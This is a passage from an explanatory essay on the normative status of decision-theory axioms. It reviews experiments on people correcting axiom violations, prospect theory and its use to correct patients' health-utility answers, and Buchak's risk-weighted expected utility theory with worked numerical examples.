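Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the same data, comparing each axiom with its opposite and accounting for each person having answered many questions. People corrected their choices reliably more often for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. A new online experiment with 451 participants tested irrelevant alternatives again and found the same pattern, but weaker, with average correction rates of 21% for the axiom and 7% for its opposite. In this experiment,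 78% of participants selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. Many of these participants must have misunderstood what they were endorsing or not been paying attention.

The other four axioms showed no reliable difference, possibly because there was too little data. For example, people corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but so few had selected its opposite that there were only seven violations to compare.

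Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people provides better evidence about independence. Participants who selected independence and then broke it changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases. The rate was the same for the opposite rule, which nobody has a good reason to follow, so some participants were apparently just making their choices consistent with whatever they had selected earlier.

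The online experiment also included a cognitive reflection test, meant to measure whether people stop to think. Among participants with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped it. People who changed their choices also responded faster, making their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. These results are some evidence against the view that reflection leads people to Savage's answer, but Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the evidence is only correlational and that people may answer quickly because their preferences are strong.

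### When breaking an axiom looks reasonable

Herweg and colleagues designed their experiment to be fairer to the case against the axioms. They removed the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" and let people revise all their answers, whether or not there was a conflict. Their main sample was 237 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. They tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a principle they also call consistency, which here requires people to treat two lotteries as interchangeable if they offer the same chances of the same prizes.

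They also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. In this pair, each column is a possible result of the draw:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

X dominates Y. Both offer a 20% chance of €30, but X offers a 62% chance of at least €9, compared with 58% for Y. But in the last column, someone who chose X gets nothing and sees that Y would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose Y. In a 1992 experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the dominated option.

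With these changes, 83% of participants selected dominance, 68% transitivity and 54% consistency. Only 40% selected branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. The experiments differed in too many ways to conclude that removing the absurd rules caused the fall, but the Ohio figure clearly depends on how researchers ask the question.

Herweg and colleagues classified a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up not selecting the axiom and still violating it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. The share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

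"Intentional" is too strong a word for many of these cases. The person had selected the axiom and then dropped it in only 29% of them, and in the rest she had never selected it and had kept breaking it. Someone who turns down a choice assistant may reject the axiom, or she may just like to choose for herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a person who agrees with a rule has little reason to select it if she expects to follow it anyway. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had selected the axiom at the start, the intentional share fell to 13% for dominance and 62.5% for branch independence.

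That restriction has its own bias because it removes the people most likely to reject the axiom, so neither way of counting is neutral. The paper's headline figure, that 52% of participants reject the normative value of the axioms, also calls for caution because it excludes everyone whose behaviour was hard to classify, more than half the sample. Those counted as rejecting the axioms' normative value make up less than a quarter of all participants.

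The experiment also tested whether the display mattered by showing another 112 people each lottery as a plain list of prizes and chances. This made dominance easy to spot, and none of these people violated it. For the other three axioms, 71% to 87% of the classifiable violations were still intentional, so the display cannot explain most of the resistance.

Support for transitivity was much weaker in Bonn than in Ohio, and the different lotteries are a likely reason. Bayle and colleagues observe that in two of Ohio's three transitivity tests, one option clearly had both a better average outcome and a better worst outcome. Anyone who violated transitivity in those tests had probably made a mistake, and people readily correct mistakes. In Bonn, fear of regret could lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and they might stand by all three choices.

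These results help Allais less than they first seem to. If people's persistence in violating independence shows that rationality does not require it, the Bonn results count in the same way against principles he wanted to keep, including transitivity and stochastic dominance.

### Why the studies seem to disagree about independence

Slovic and Tversky found that people stand by their violations of independence, and Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that people left most of them uncorrected. Nielsen and Rehbeck are widely cited for finding that people correct their violations, but that result combines six axioms. For independence alone, people in Ohio corrected 34% of their violations and left 47% unresolved.

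Participants in Ohio corrected a third of their violations, while Slovic and Tversky's participants corrected only a few. Payment is an unlikely explanation, because the more recent experiments with written arguments met modern standards and agreed with the original. The procedures probably matter more. Everyone who reviewed a conflict in Ohio had already selected the axiom, so they were choosing between two of their own answers, one of which was a general rule that mentioned no particular prizes. Slovic and Tversky included people who had never endorsed the principle, and their arguments concerned the actual lotteries, so participants could see what they would give up by following it. A person can like independence as a general rule but dislike the choice it requires when one option is a certain million.

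Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. They also suggest that people don't correct these violations because mixed lotteries are too complicated for them to recognise the conflict. Each explanation could be true of some people, but both can't explain the same person's choice, since she has to see the conflict before she can reject the axiom because of it. Slovic and Tversky's written arguments make participants more likely to see the conflict but don't ensure that they do, because a participant can read an argument without following it.

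### Does acceptance make a rule rational?

Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she fully understood the axiom and her choices. By this definition, the same choice can be a mistake for one person and not for another, which makes the definition useful for giving advice. Dietrich and colleagues objected that an economist who sees inconsistent preferences does not know which to correct, but here the person can tell the economist. A retirement adviser who applies independence to her savings may be helping her do what she wants if she wants her choices to satisfy that axiom, but would be overruling her if she has thought about it and given it up.

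Savage's opponents could accept all of this and still deny that independence binds everyone, because some people wanting to follow it does not show that others must. A rule's popularity does not show that it is rational either. About half of the participants in the online experiment by Bayle and colleagues endorsed the opposite of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and few people would call that opposite rule rational as a result.

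Rejecting an axiom after reflection does not settle whether rationality requires it, either. In Ohio, people who had broken dominance dropped it in 21% of conflicts, while those who had broken independence dropped it in 16%. If dropping an axiom were enough to show that rationality does not require it, the case against dominance would be stronger than the case against independence. Arguments from these experiments for or against an axiom of rationality assume that brief reflection in a laboratory makes people reliable judges of the axioms, and the dominance results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

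## Prospect theory and the correction of human choices

In 1979 the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, a model that predicts the common departures from expected utility theory. They revised it in 1992. They denied that it was a standard of rational choice. Health economists have since used it to correct patients' answers before recommending treatments, and engineers have borrowed its value function to train language models. Anyone who uses the model to correct people's choices has to decide which of the features it describes are mistakes.

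### The 1992 model and one bet

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, change the expected utility formula in two ways. People value gains and losses measured from a reference point, often what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the outcome's probability.

The value of a gain or loss of x dollars is

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

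v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss

The exponent makes each extra dollar count for slightly less the further one moves from the reference point, in either direction. The multiplier 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than an equal gain. The weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 99% chance gets 0.91. All four parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley, who spent three hour-long sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums.

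Take a bet with a 50% chance of winning $150 and a 50% chance of losing $100. It pays $25 on average. Its value in the model is

0.421 × 150^0.88 − 0.454 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ 34.6 − 58.8 = −24.2

Refusing has a value of zero, so the model predicts that people refuse the bet. Loss aversion causes this. If we replace the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 with 1, the total rises to about +8.5 and the model predicts that people take the bet.

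The medians do not reproduce the students' own answers exactly. For a bet with an even chance of losing $100, the model predicts acceptance only if the possible gain is at least about $274, but the median student asked for only $202. By either figure, a person would refuse the bet if it offered $150.

The weights explain another pattern in the students' choices. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78, which is risk seeking for the unlikely gain and risk aversion for the likely one. The attitudes reversed for losses. The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a sure loss of $84. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. Low stakes do not seem to explain it. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing where students earned about three times their normal monthly income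 in one session and still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff.

### Weights for more than two prizes

The 1979 model weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose a clearly worse gamble. Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, gives an example. One gamble pays $100 with a 1% chance, $99 with a 1% chance and $98 otherwise. Another pays $102 or $101 with equal chances. The worst result of the second gamble is better than the best result of the first, but the weights add up to about 0.98 for the first and only 0.84 for the second, so the model predicts that people choose the first. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by assuming that people begin by discarding any option that is obviously dominated.

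The economist John Quiggin found a better solution, in which the weight of a prize is w(the chance of that prize or a better one) minus w(the chance of a better one). According to *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025), Quiggin was an unknown master's student in 1977, when an economics journal published a similar model with the same flaw, and he was one of ten people who wrote in to point it out. The 1992 version of prospect theory applies his method to gains and losses separately, so it never predicts a dominated choice.

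Prospect theory can also explain the Allais preferences. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.009. A 1% risk of getting nothing therefore matters far more when the alternative is a guaranteed million. With the published exponent, the model does not predict these preferences, because $5 million is worth about four times as much as $1 million and B beats A. But the students' gambles went no higher than $400, and an exponent fitted to such sums may not apply to millions. With an exponent of 0.2, the model predicts A and D.

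### The same money described twice

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked 70 people to imagine that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds and had to choose between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. Of this group, 84% took the sure gain. A second group of 68 imagined that they had received 2,000 pounds and had to choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Only 31% took the sure loss.

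Both groups had the same choice between ending up with 1,500 pounds for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. The model predicts the reversal because people treat the money they have just received as the reference point. A gain of 500 pounds has about 54% of the value of a gain of 1,000, and the same ratio holds for losses. An even chance gets a weight of only 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, so the gamble is worse than the sure gain but not as bad as the sure loss.

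This dependence on wording is a framing effect, like the one in the lung cancer study. It violates the norm that Tversky and Kahneman call description invariance, and it is the clearest reason not to read prospect theory as a normative theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people usually correct inconsistent preferences when they notice them, but often have no opportunity to notice.

Many economists admitted that people were not fully rational but still used the normative theory to describe their behaviour, because they thought irrational behaviour was too chaotic to model. In their 1992 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also respond to this argument, saying that human choices are orderly even though they are not always rational. If they are right, economists can give up the assumption of rationality and still make predictions.

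### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that expected utility theory has absurd consequences if it explains people's refusal of small favourable bets by the diminishing marginal utility of money.

Suppose a woman maximises expected utility and, at any level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Suppose also that she refuses only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Let one unit be the utility she would lose if her current wealth fell by $100.

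1. Gaining $110 is worth at most one unit, or she would take the bet.
2. If she were $110 richer, she would still refuse the bet. The next $110 would therefore be worth at most as much as the last $100 she then owned. That $100 is the upper part of the $110 she has just gained, so it is worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
3. By the same reasoning, every further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the previous $110. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so no prize, however large, is worth more than 11 units.
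4. In the other direction, the first and second $100 she loses cost her at least 1 unit each, the third and fourth at least 1.1 each, the fifth and sixth at least 1.21 each, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs her at least 12.2 units.

She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that bet, so the falling value of each extra dollar cannot be the whole reason people refuse the small bet.

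Rabin thought the real explanation was loss aversion. With its median parameters, prospect theory predicts that people refuse the small bet but risk $1,000 once the possible gain is more than about $2,740. The model avoids the absurd result because each bet starts from a new reference point, so caution about one $100 loss does not build up into extreme caution about larger sums.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano replied in 2006 that the premise about wealth is wrong, since people would not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. But the proof only requires that they refuse it over a modest range. If the woman would refuse whenever her wealth was between $1,000 below and $11,000 above its present level, steps 1 to 4 still imply that she must refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of $1.5 million.

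James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out, also in 2006, that the theorem assumes people attach utility to total wealth. The axioms of expected utility theory don't require this. Someone could attach utility to the income from each bet instead. This keeps the axioms, but it lets a person treat the same final wealth differently depending on where she started, as Kahneman and Tversky's two groups did. Defenders of expected utility as a normative theory may not want to accept that.

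People also have practical reasons to refuse favourable bets. A commenter on *Rabin's Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that real bets have transaction costs and that a stranger who offers a favourable one may be a swindler. Being wary of strangers is sensible, but it doesn't explain why people refuse such bets in experiments that exclude these risks.

The theorem leaves open whether refusing the small bet is a mistake, but it removes the most respectable justification for refusing, which is that each extra dollar matters less as wealth grows. Someone with $10,000 and the square-root utility function from the first section would take the bet, so a person who refuses it either cares about something besides her final wealth or is choosing badly by her own standards.

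### How well the model describes people

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items, although some effects were weaker. Wakker calls prospect theory the leading empirical theory of decision under risk and notes that people who propose new models usually compare them with it.

Replicating the patterns shows that the phenomena are real, but not that the 1992 formula explains them. Birnbaum tests the formula with choices for which it makes the same prediction whatever its parameters are. In one of these, people choose between two gambles:

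| Gamble | Chances and prizes |
|---|---|
| K | 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12 |
| L | 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12 |

K dominates L, so the 1992 model predicts that people choose K. About 70% of undergraduates chose L, and Birnbaum reports similar results from dozens of studies with different participants, incentives and displays. A likely reason is that L lists two good prizes and one bad one, while K lists one good prize and two bad ones. In Birnbaum's model, people shift some of their attention from better outcomes to worse ones, and splitting an outcome into two entries draws more attention to it. He used the model to design this choice before he ran the experiment, so the result is better evidence for the model than if he had fitted it to the data afterwards.

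Birnbaum also split the Allais lotteries into parts. If people value certainty as the 1992 weights imply, they should still show the Allais pattern when both lotteries in each pair list their chances in matching pieces. People violated independence with this display, but in the opposite direction to what the model predicts. This complicates the dispute between Allais and Savage, because Savage's table of tickets also splits the lotteries into matching pieces. Some of the original pattern may come from how the lotteries are written, which would make it weaker evidence of a considered attitude to certainty.

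Wakker accepts that people sometimes choose dominated options, but argues that these cases are very special and do not justify a model that predicts many other kinds of dominated choices. He also complains that critics judge models only by how well they fit the data, not by whether they make psychological sense. This is a fair defence of prospect theory as a way to think about risk, but a weaker defence of its numerical predictions.

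Those predictions have done poorly in large comparisons. Wakker praises the competitions that Ido Erev and colleagues described in 2017 for giving every theory a fair chance. The best entries were variants of a model in which people combine an option's true average payoff with a few outcomes they imagine. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to compare theories on nearly 10,000 choice problems. Prospect theory did better than expected utility theory, but models in which a gamble's value depends on the other gamble in the choice did better than both.

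Individual measurements are less reliable than averages. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their two answers averaged only 0.55. The students also had no general taste for or against risk, since their caution in one type of gamble was almost unrelated to their caution in some of the others. In a study that Birnbaum describes, participants changed their answers to one repeated question 20% of the time and to another 31% of the time.

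Researchers also disagree about where the reference point lies. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, note that earlier applications had used the status quo, a past status quo and the average of the chosen lottery. Several papers have even claimed that loss aversion disappears when stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023) reply in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* that the measure used in those papers can confuse loss aversion with the other parts of the model.

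### Correcting a patient's answers

Despite these weaknesses, prospect theory can help someone who accepts expected utility theory as the standard. To recommend a treatment by expected utility, a doctor usually infers the patient's utilities from her answers to questions about gambles. If people distort gambles in the ways prospect theory describes, their answers will give the wrong utilities. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose removing these distortions before applying expected utility. They intend this for cases in which an adviser cannot resolve the biases by talking with the person.

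Suppose a woman expects to live another 20 years with chronic back pain. Her doctor asks her to imagine a treatment that either gives her those 20 years in full health or kills her at once, and asks what chance of success would make it just as good as living with the pain. She answers 90%. Doctors and economists call this question the standard gamble. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected utility theory implies that life with the pain has a utility of 0.90.

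Prospect theory gives a different result. She takes life with the pain, whose utility we can call U, as her reference point. A successful treatment is then a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. Since the gamble is exactly as good as staying where she is, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(0.90) × (1 − U) = 2.25 × w⁻(0.10) × U

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ is the one for losses. With the 1992 medians, w⁺(0.90) is about 0.712 and w⁻(0.10) is about 0.170, so U is about 0.65. On this account, she demanded a 90% chance of success partly because she overweighted the 10% risk of death and partly because she counted death as a loss.

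Suppose a surgeon offers the patient an operation with a 75% chance of full health and a 25% chance of death, which gives it an expected utility of 0.75. By expected utility, she should live with the pain if its utility is the uncorrected 0.90, but have the operation if it is the corrected 0.65.

The correction also matters for public spending. Health economists measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life multiplied by the utility of the person's health. Safely curing this woman's pain for 20 years would gain her 2 such years on the uncorrected figure and 7 on the corrected one, which would make the treatment look three and a half times as valuable.

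The best argument for correcting answers is that different questions give different utilities for the same state of health. In another common method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with an illness. It usually gives lower utilities than the standard gamble, so a health service's priorities can depend on which method it uses. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 99 students in Rotterdam about three states of health with both methods. They measured each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of extra years, and used these to correct the answers. The two methods had given significantly different utilities for all three states, but the differences disappeared after correction. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time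 trade‐off*, extended part of the approach to 150 members of the public.

Agreement between the two methods is an achievement, but it doesn't prove that the corrected figure is what the patient's health is worth to her, because both methods could be wrong. The formula also applies only if she takes the pain, rather than full health, as her reference point.

### Is it a distortion or what she wants?

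The woman with back pain said she would not accept more than a 10% risk of death, but according to the corrected calculation she should accept a 25% risk. Defenders of the correction usually say it is paternalistic only about means, because the doctor accepts how much the woman values health and life and corrects only how she pursues them.

Johanna Thoma disputes this defence in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, a paper on what economists call "debiased" welfare analysis. She argues that the things a person cares about can include how much to risk for a better average result. If the woman is cautious because she thinks a small chance of dying is not worth taking, the doctor has replaced one of her ends with an expected utility calculation.

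On the formal reading of utility from the first section, there is no utility function to recover from the woman's answers, because her preferences among gambles violate the axioms. The correction therefore needs something like the substantive reading, on which life with back pain has a particular value for her whatever she thinks of gambles. It also needs the premise that she ought to be risk-neutral about that value. Prospect theory cannot supply either premise, however accurately it describes her.

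Glenn Harrison and Don Ross object partly on empirical grounds. In *The Empirical Adequacy of Cumulative Prospect Theory and Its Implications for Normative Assessment* (2017), they report that expected utility theory fits some people, and that a model with probability weighting but no separate treatment of losses fits most of the rest better than prospect theory does. If so, correcting everyone's choices for a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 means correcting many people for a distortion they don't have. Harrison and Ross also think that an economist judging whether a product is good for someone should use the risk attitudes that person displays, including any probability weighting.

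This advice is easiest to follow when a person displays one consistent attitude. If her answers to the standard gamble and the time trade-off conflict, she has displayed two, and the economist can't respect both. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, offers a way to keep the correction without claiming to know what she truly prefers. He argues that "true preference" and "bias" have no empirical basis in this kind of work, because nobody has observed the supposed undistorted preferences. But he thinks one can read the method of Bleichrodt and colleagues as a way to turn inconsistent survey answers into a usable measure of welfare. Lipman and colleagues (2019) similarly use the word "bias" without claiming that people who depart from expected utility theory are irrational.

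Sugden's reading works well for a health service, which needs one figure for back pain and has only conflicting answers to base it on. It gives a doctor much less authority over the woman herself, because her answer to the standard gamble is close to the decision she faces and the doctor can ask her what she meant.

### Which parts are mistakes?

The case for calling a reference point an error is strongest when it depends only on wording. Kahneman and Tversky's two groups read different descriptions, but the descriptions did not differ in anything the groups could reasonably want from the money. Other reference points reflect real differences between outcomes. Losing a home after living in it for years differs from never having owned it, because the owner has made plans and formed attachments that depend on it. An adviser who ignored this difference would describe the outcomes in too little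 detail.

Probability weighting may be either an error or an attitude. Wakker interprets the shape of the weighting function as insensitivity, meaning that people understand probabilities poorly and don't distinguish enough between them. If a patient fears a 1% risk as if it were 4% because she can't picture one in a hundred, she has misjudged a fact, and a doctor should help her see it correctly. People who choose a dominated gamble because its good prizes appear on two lines make a similar mistake. But someone else might understand the risk perfectly and still want to give the worst outcome extra weight, which Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory counts as rational. The weighting function could look the same for both people, so an adviser has to explain the probabilities, perhaps with a picture of a hundred patients, and see whether the answer changes.

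Loss aversion is hardest to defend when the losses are small and frequent. Someone who turns down a hundred offers of the bet on winning $150 or losing $100 gives up $2,500 on average to avoid a less than 2% chance of ending up behind. Most people who saw that calculation would probably regret their refusals. A single choice that could end in death is different, because there are no later rounds to make up for a bad result and the woman's reluctance does not depend on a trick of wording. It is even harder to justify applying to her a multiplier that came from students' choices about a few hundred dollars.

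In her case, correcting only the probability weights lowers the figure from 0.90 to 0.81. Under the model, this is also the chance of success she would demand if she weighed the probabilities accurately but kept her aversion to loss. If some of her weighting is deliberate, the figure should stay closer to 0.90. Either way it is above 0.75, so the doctor should not recommend the operation.

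## Risk-weighted expected utility as a theory of rational choice

A patient may give the risk of death extra weight even when she knows exactly how small it is. Prospect theory can predict her answers but not justify them, and they are a mistake under expected utility theory on the substantive reading of utility. They are rational under risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU), which Lara Buchak set out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. REU adds the agent's attitude to risk to the utilities and probabilities of expected utility theory, as Buchak explains in her summary of the book, *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017).

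### Starting from the worst outcome

There are two ways to calculate an expected utility. One is to multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results. The other is to start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. If o₁ is the worst outcome, oₙ is the best and P₂ is the probability of getting o₂ or better, then

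EU(A) = u(o₁) + P₂ × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + Pₙ × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

Both methods give the same answer. Buchak uses the second and makes one change, which is to put each of these probabilities through a function r:

REU(A) = u(o₁) + r(P₂) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

According to the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality*, r must rise continuously from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the agent is risk-averse. If r(p) is the square root of p, the same chance gets a weight of about 71%, so the agent is risk-seeking.

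Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p². The four Allais lotteries then score:

- A (a certain $1 million): 1
- B (10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing): 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C (11% chance of $1 million): 0 + 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D (10% chance of $5 million): 0 + 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, which are the Allais preferences. Lowering the chance of winning a million from 100% to 99% reduces the gamble's value to her by about 0.02 units, but lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces the value by only about 0.002. In expected utility theory, each change would reduce the value by 0.01.

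With this r, the REU of a gamble is the average utility of the worse result when the gamble is played twice, because the chance that both results reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

This weighting is very cautious. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. The toss is worth 50 on average, but it scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 because the 50% chance of winning gets a weight of only 0.25. With this weighting, someone who valued every dollar equally would risk $100 on a coin toss only if she could win more than $300. She would also risk $1,000 to win anything over $3,000, so she avoids the absurd result in Rabin's theorem, where refusing a small bet committed a person to refusing a bet that could win a billion dollars.

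### Means and ends

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather have a guarantee than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to represent both of them with a concave utility function, although only Alice values the second $50 less than the first.

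Buchak's defence of Bob begins with the idea that decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. An agent must judge how much she values each end and how likely each action is to achieve it. But two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to take a good chance of something decent or a small chance of something excellent. Buchak thinks that choosing between these strategies is a third judgment, which agents may reasonably make differently. Expected utility theory allows only one strategy, which is to choose the action with the highest average utility.

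This argument raises a real question, but it doesn't prove that more than one answer is rational. A defender of expected utility can agree that taking the average is a further commitment and argue that independence requires it. Buchak acknowledges there may be good arguments for the average. She first wants to establish what people like Bob are doing, so that we can judge whether it is a reasonable way to pursue an end.

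Her defence also relies on common intuitions. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) says that a decision theory should explain a body of data that includes people's choices in experiments, their intuitions about imagined cases, the reasons they give and whether they keep their preferences after hearing the other side. The explanation combines a theory of rational preference with a list of common errors. She places the weighting of outcomes by rank in the theory of rational preference, partly because people tend to stand by the Allais preferences after hearing the argument against them, whereas they correct intransitive preferences.

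The further premise is that a normative theory gains support if it makes sense of what people, on reflection, take to be their reasons. Even if we grant this, Buchak faces the same difficulty as Allais, because REU requires transitivity and people in the Bonn experiment also persisted in many violations of it.

Buchak reports that in one of Kenneth MacCrimmon's experiments in the 1960s, 40% of participants made the Allais choices, but 80% thought the written argument for those choices was more logical than the argument for Savage's principle. In a second experiment, which described the options less numerically, 50% thought so. The argument for the Allais choices therefore appeals to some people who don't make them, but its appeal may depend on how the options are presented.

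The philosopher James Joyce, a critic of REU, argues that the Allais preferences come from an irrational reaction to losses. A person offered a guaranteed million starts to think of it as hers, so getting nothing feels like a loss, and she gives losses too much weight. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational, but denies that it explains everyone's choices. She cites a study in which Adam Oliver gave 38 people a version of the lotteries with health outcomes. Fourteen had the Allais preferences, and seven of these gave reasons for both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture.

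Seven people are too few to show how common each reason is, but Buchak's theory doesn't depend on that. If Bob's reasoning is good, it is good even if few people share it. The intuitions give us a reason to take his attitude seriously, but whether it is rational depends on whether the argument about means and ends succeeds and whether the attitude has unacceptable consequences.

### The difference from prospect theory

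REU and the 1992 version of prospect theory both weight an outcome according to its rank among the possible outcomes, and their formulas have the same structure for gambles that involve only gains. They differ over losses because REU has no reference point. It assigns the same value to ending up with 1,500 pounds whether the person thinks of this as a gain from 1,000 or a loss from 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky's two groups made opposite choices because the wording differed, which an agent who follows REU cannot do.

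The weights in prospect theory may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the probabilities, whereas Buchak's r applies to the agent's actual beliefs about the probabilities and is part of the agent's reason for choosing as she does.

Buchak is not trying to fit all behaviour, so many failed predictions do not count against her theory. She can call it an error when people choose a dominated gamble, as most of Birnbaum's undergraduates did. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* notes that a single risk function r also cannot reproduce the whole pattern of caution about likely gains and risk-taking about likely losses, but Buchak does not try to include that pattern.

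Armendt argues that because a strategy has a starting point, it may be reasonable to care about gains and losses relative to that point, without accepting every shift in the reference point that wording can cause. Someone who has lived in a family home for years, for example, has this kind of concern about losing it. Buchak could describe losing the home as a different outcome from never having owned it, but then the concern would enter through the person's utilities and not through the risk function r.

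### When the million is not certain

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem for the theory's most famous application. Money is valuable for what it leads to, which nobody knows in advance. Option A is therefore a gamble too, because a person who wins a million dollars may still fall ill, lose a lawsuit or buy a house with lead in the soil.

Replacing an uncertain prize with its average utility never changes the value of a gamble in expected utility theory, but it can in risk-weighted expected utility theory. For example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility scores 5/9 when r(p) = p². The two lower outcomes can be treated as one prize, an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 1/4 by itself. Replacing both outcomes with 1/4 lowers the score of the whole gamble to 4/9. Buchak therefore holds that the formula applies only to final outcomes, described in enough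 detail to include everything the agent cares about.

Thoma and Weisberg replaced each of the three prizes with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², the risk-weighted expected utility is about 0.887 for A and about 0.900 for B. The agent now prefers B to A and still prefers D to C, as expected utility theory recommends with these utilities.

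Background uncertainty lowers A's value more than B's, as the picture of the two plays shows. Under A, both plays come from the same bell curve, so keeping the worse one lowers the value by about 0.11 units. Under B, one play sometimes gives $5 million and the other $1 million. The worse result is then almost always the one with the smaller prize, so the spread of the curves makes little difference. Background uncertainty therefore lowers B's value by only about 0.09 units. The difference between the two reductions is larger than A's original lead of 0.0099, so B now ranks above A.

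Making the person more cautious does not solve the problem. Thoma and Weisberg tried other exponents in place of 2 and found none that gave the Allais preferences when the standard deviation was 0.2 or more. At 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to 2.9 work, but a standard deviation that small means the person is virtually certain that her life would go better with the million than without it.

Buchak makes two replies. The first is that the model is unrealistic. For most people, $5 million is probably less than twice as good as $1 million. A fortune also makes the worst possibilities much less likely, so its bell curve should be lopsided, with most of the probability near the top and a long tail of bad results. If $5 million is only 1.3 times as good as $1 million and the curves are lopsided, r(p) = p² again yields the Allais preferences for a spread of up to 0.17. Buchak admits all these figures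 are speculative.

Her second reply is that people take the lotteries at face value, as we expect with any thought experiment, and treat the million as a sure good. The lotteries matter because they reveal a way of reasoning that expected utility theory leaves out. If background uncertainty means that this reasoning does not apply to real money, people have misapplied good reasoning.

The second reply is better, but it reduces the practical importance of the theory. Suppose a woman values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². She would pay up to 50 cents to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $1. If her wealth is already uncertain for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $10, she would pay only about 3 cents. The more uncertainty a person already faces, the closer REU comes to expected utility for small additional risks. Its advice still differs from that of expected utility when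 a single decision accounts for much of what is at stake, as the operation did for the woman with back pain.

### Putting the risk into the outcomes

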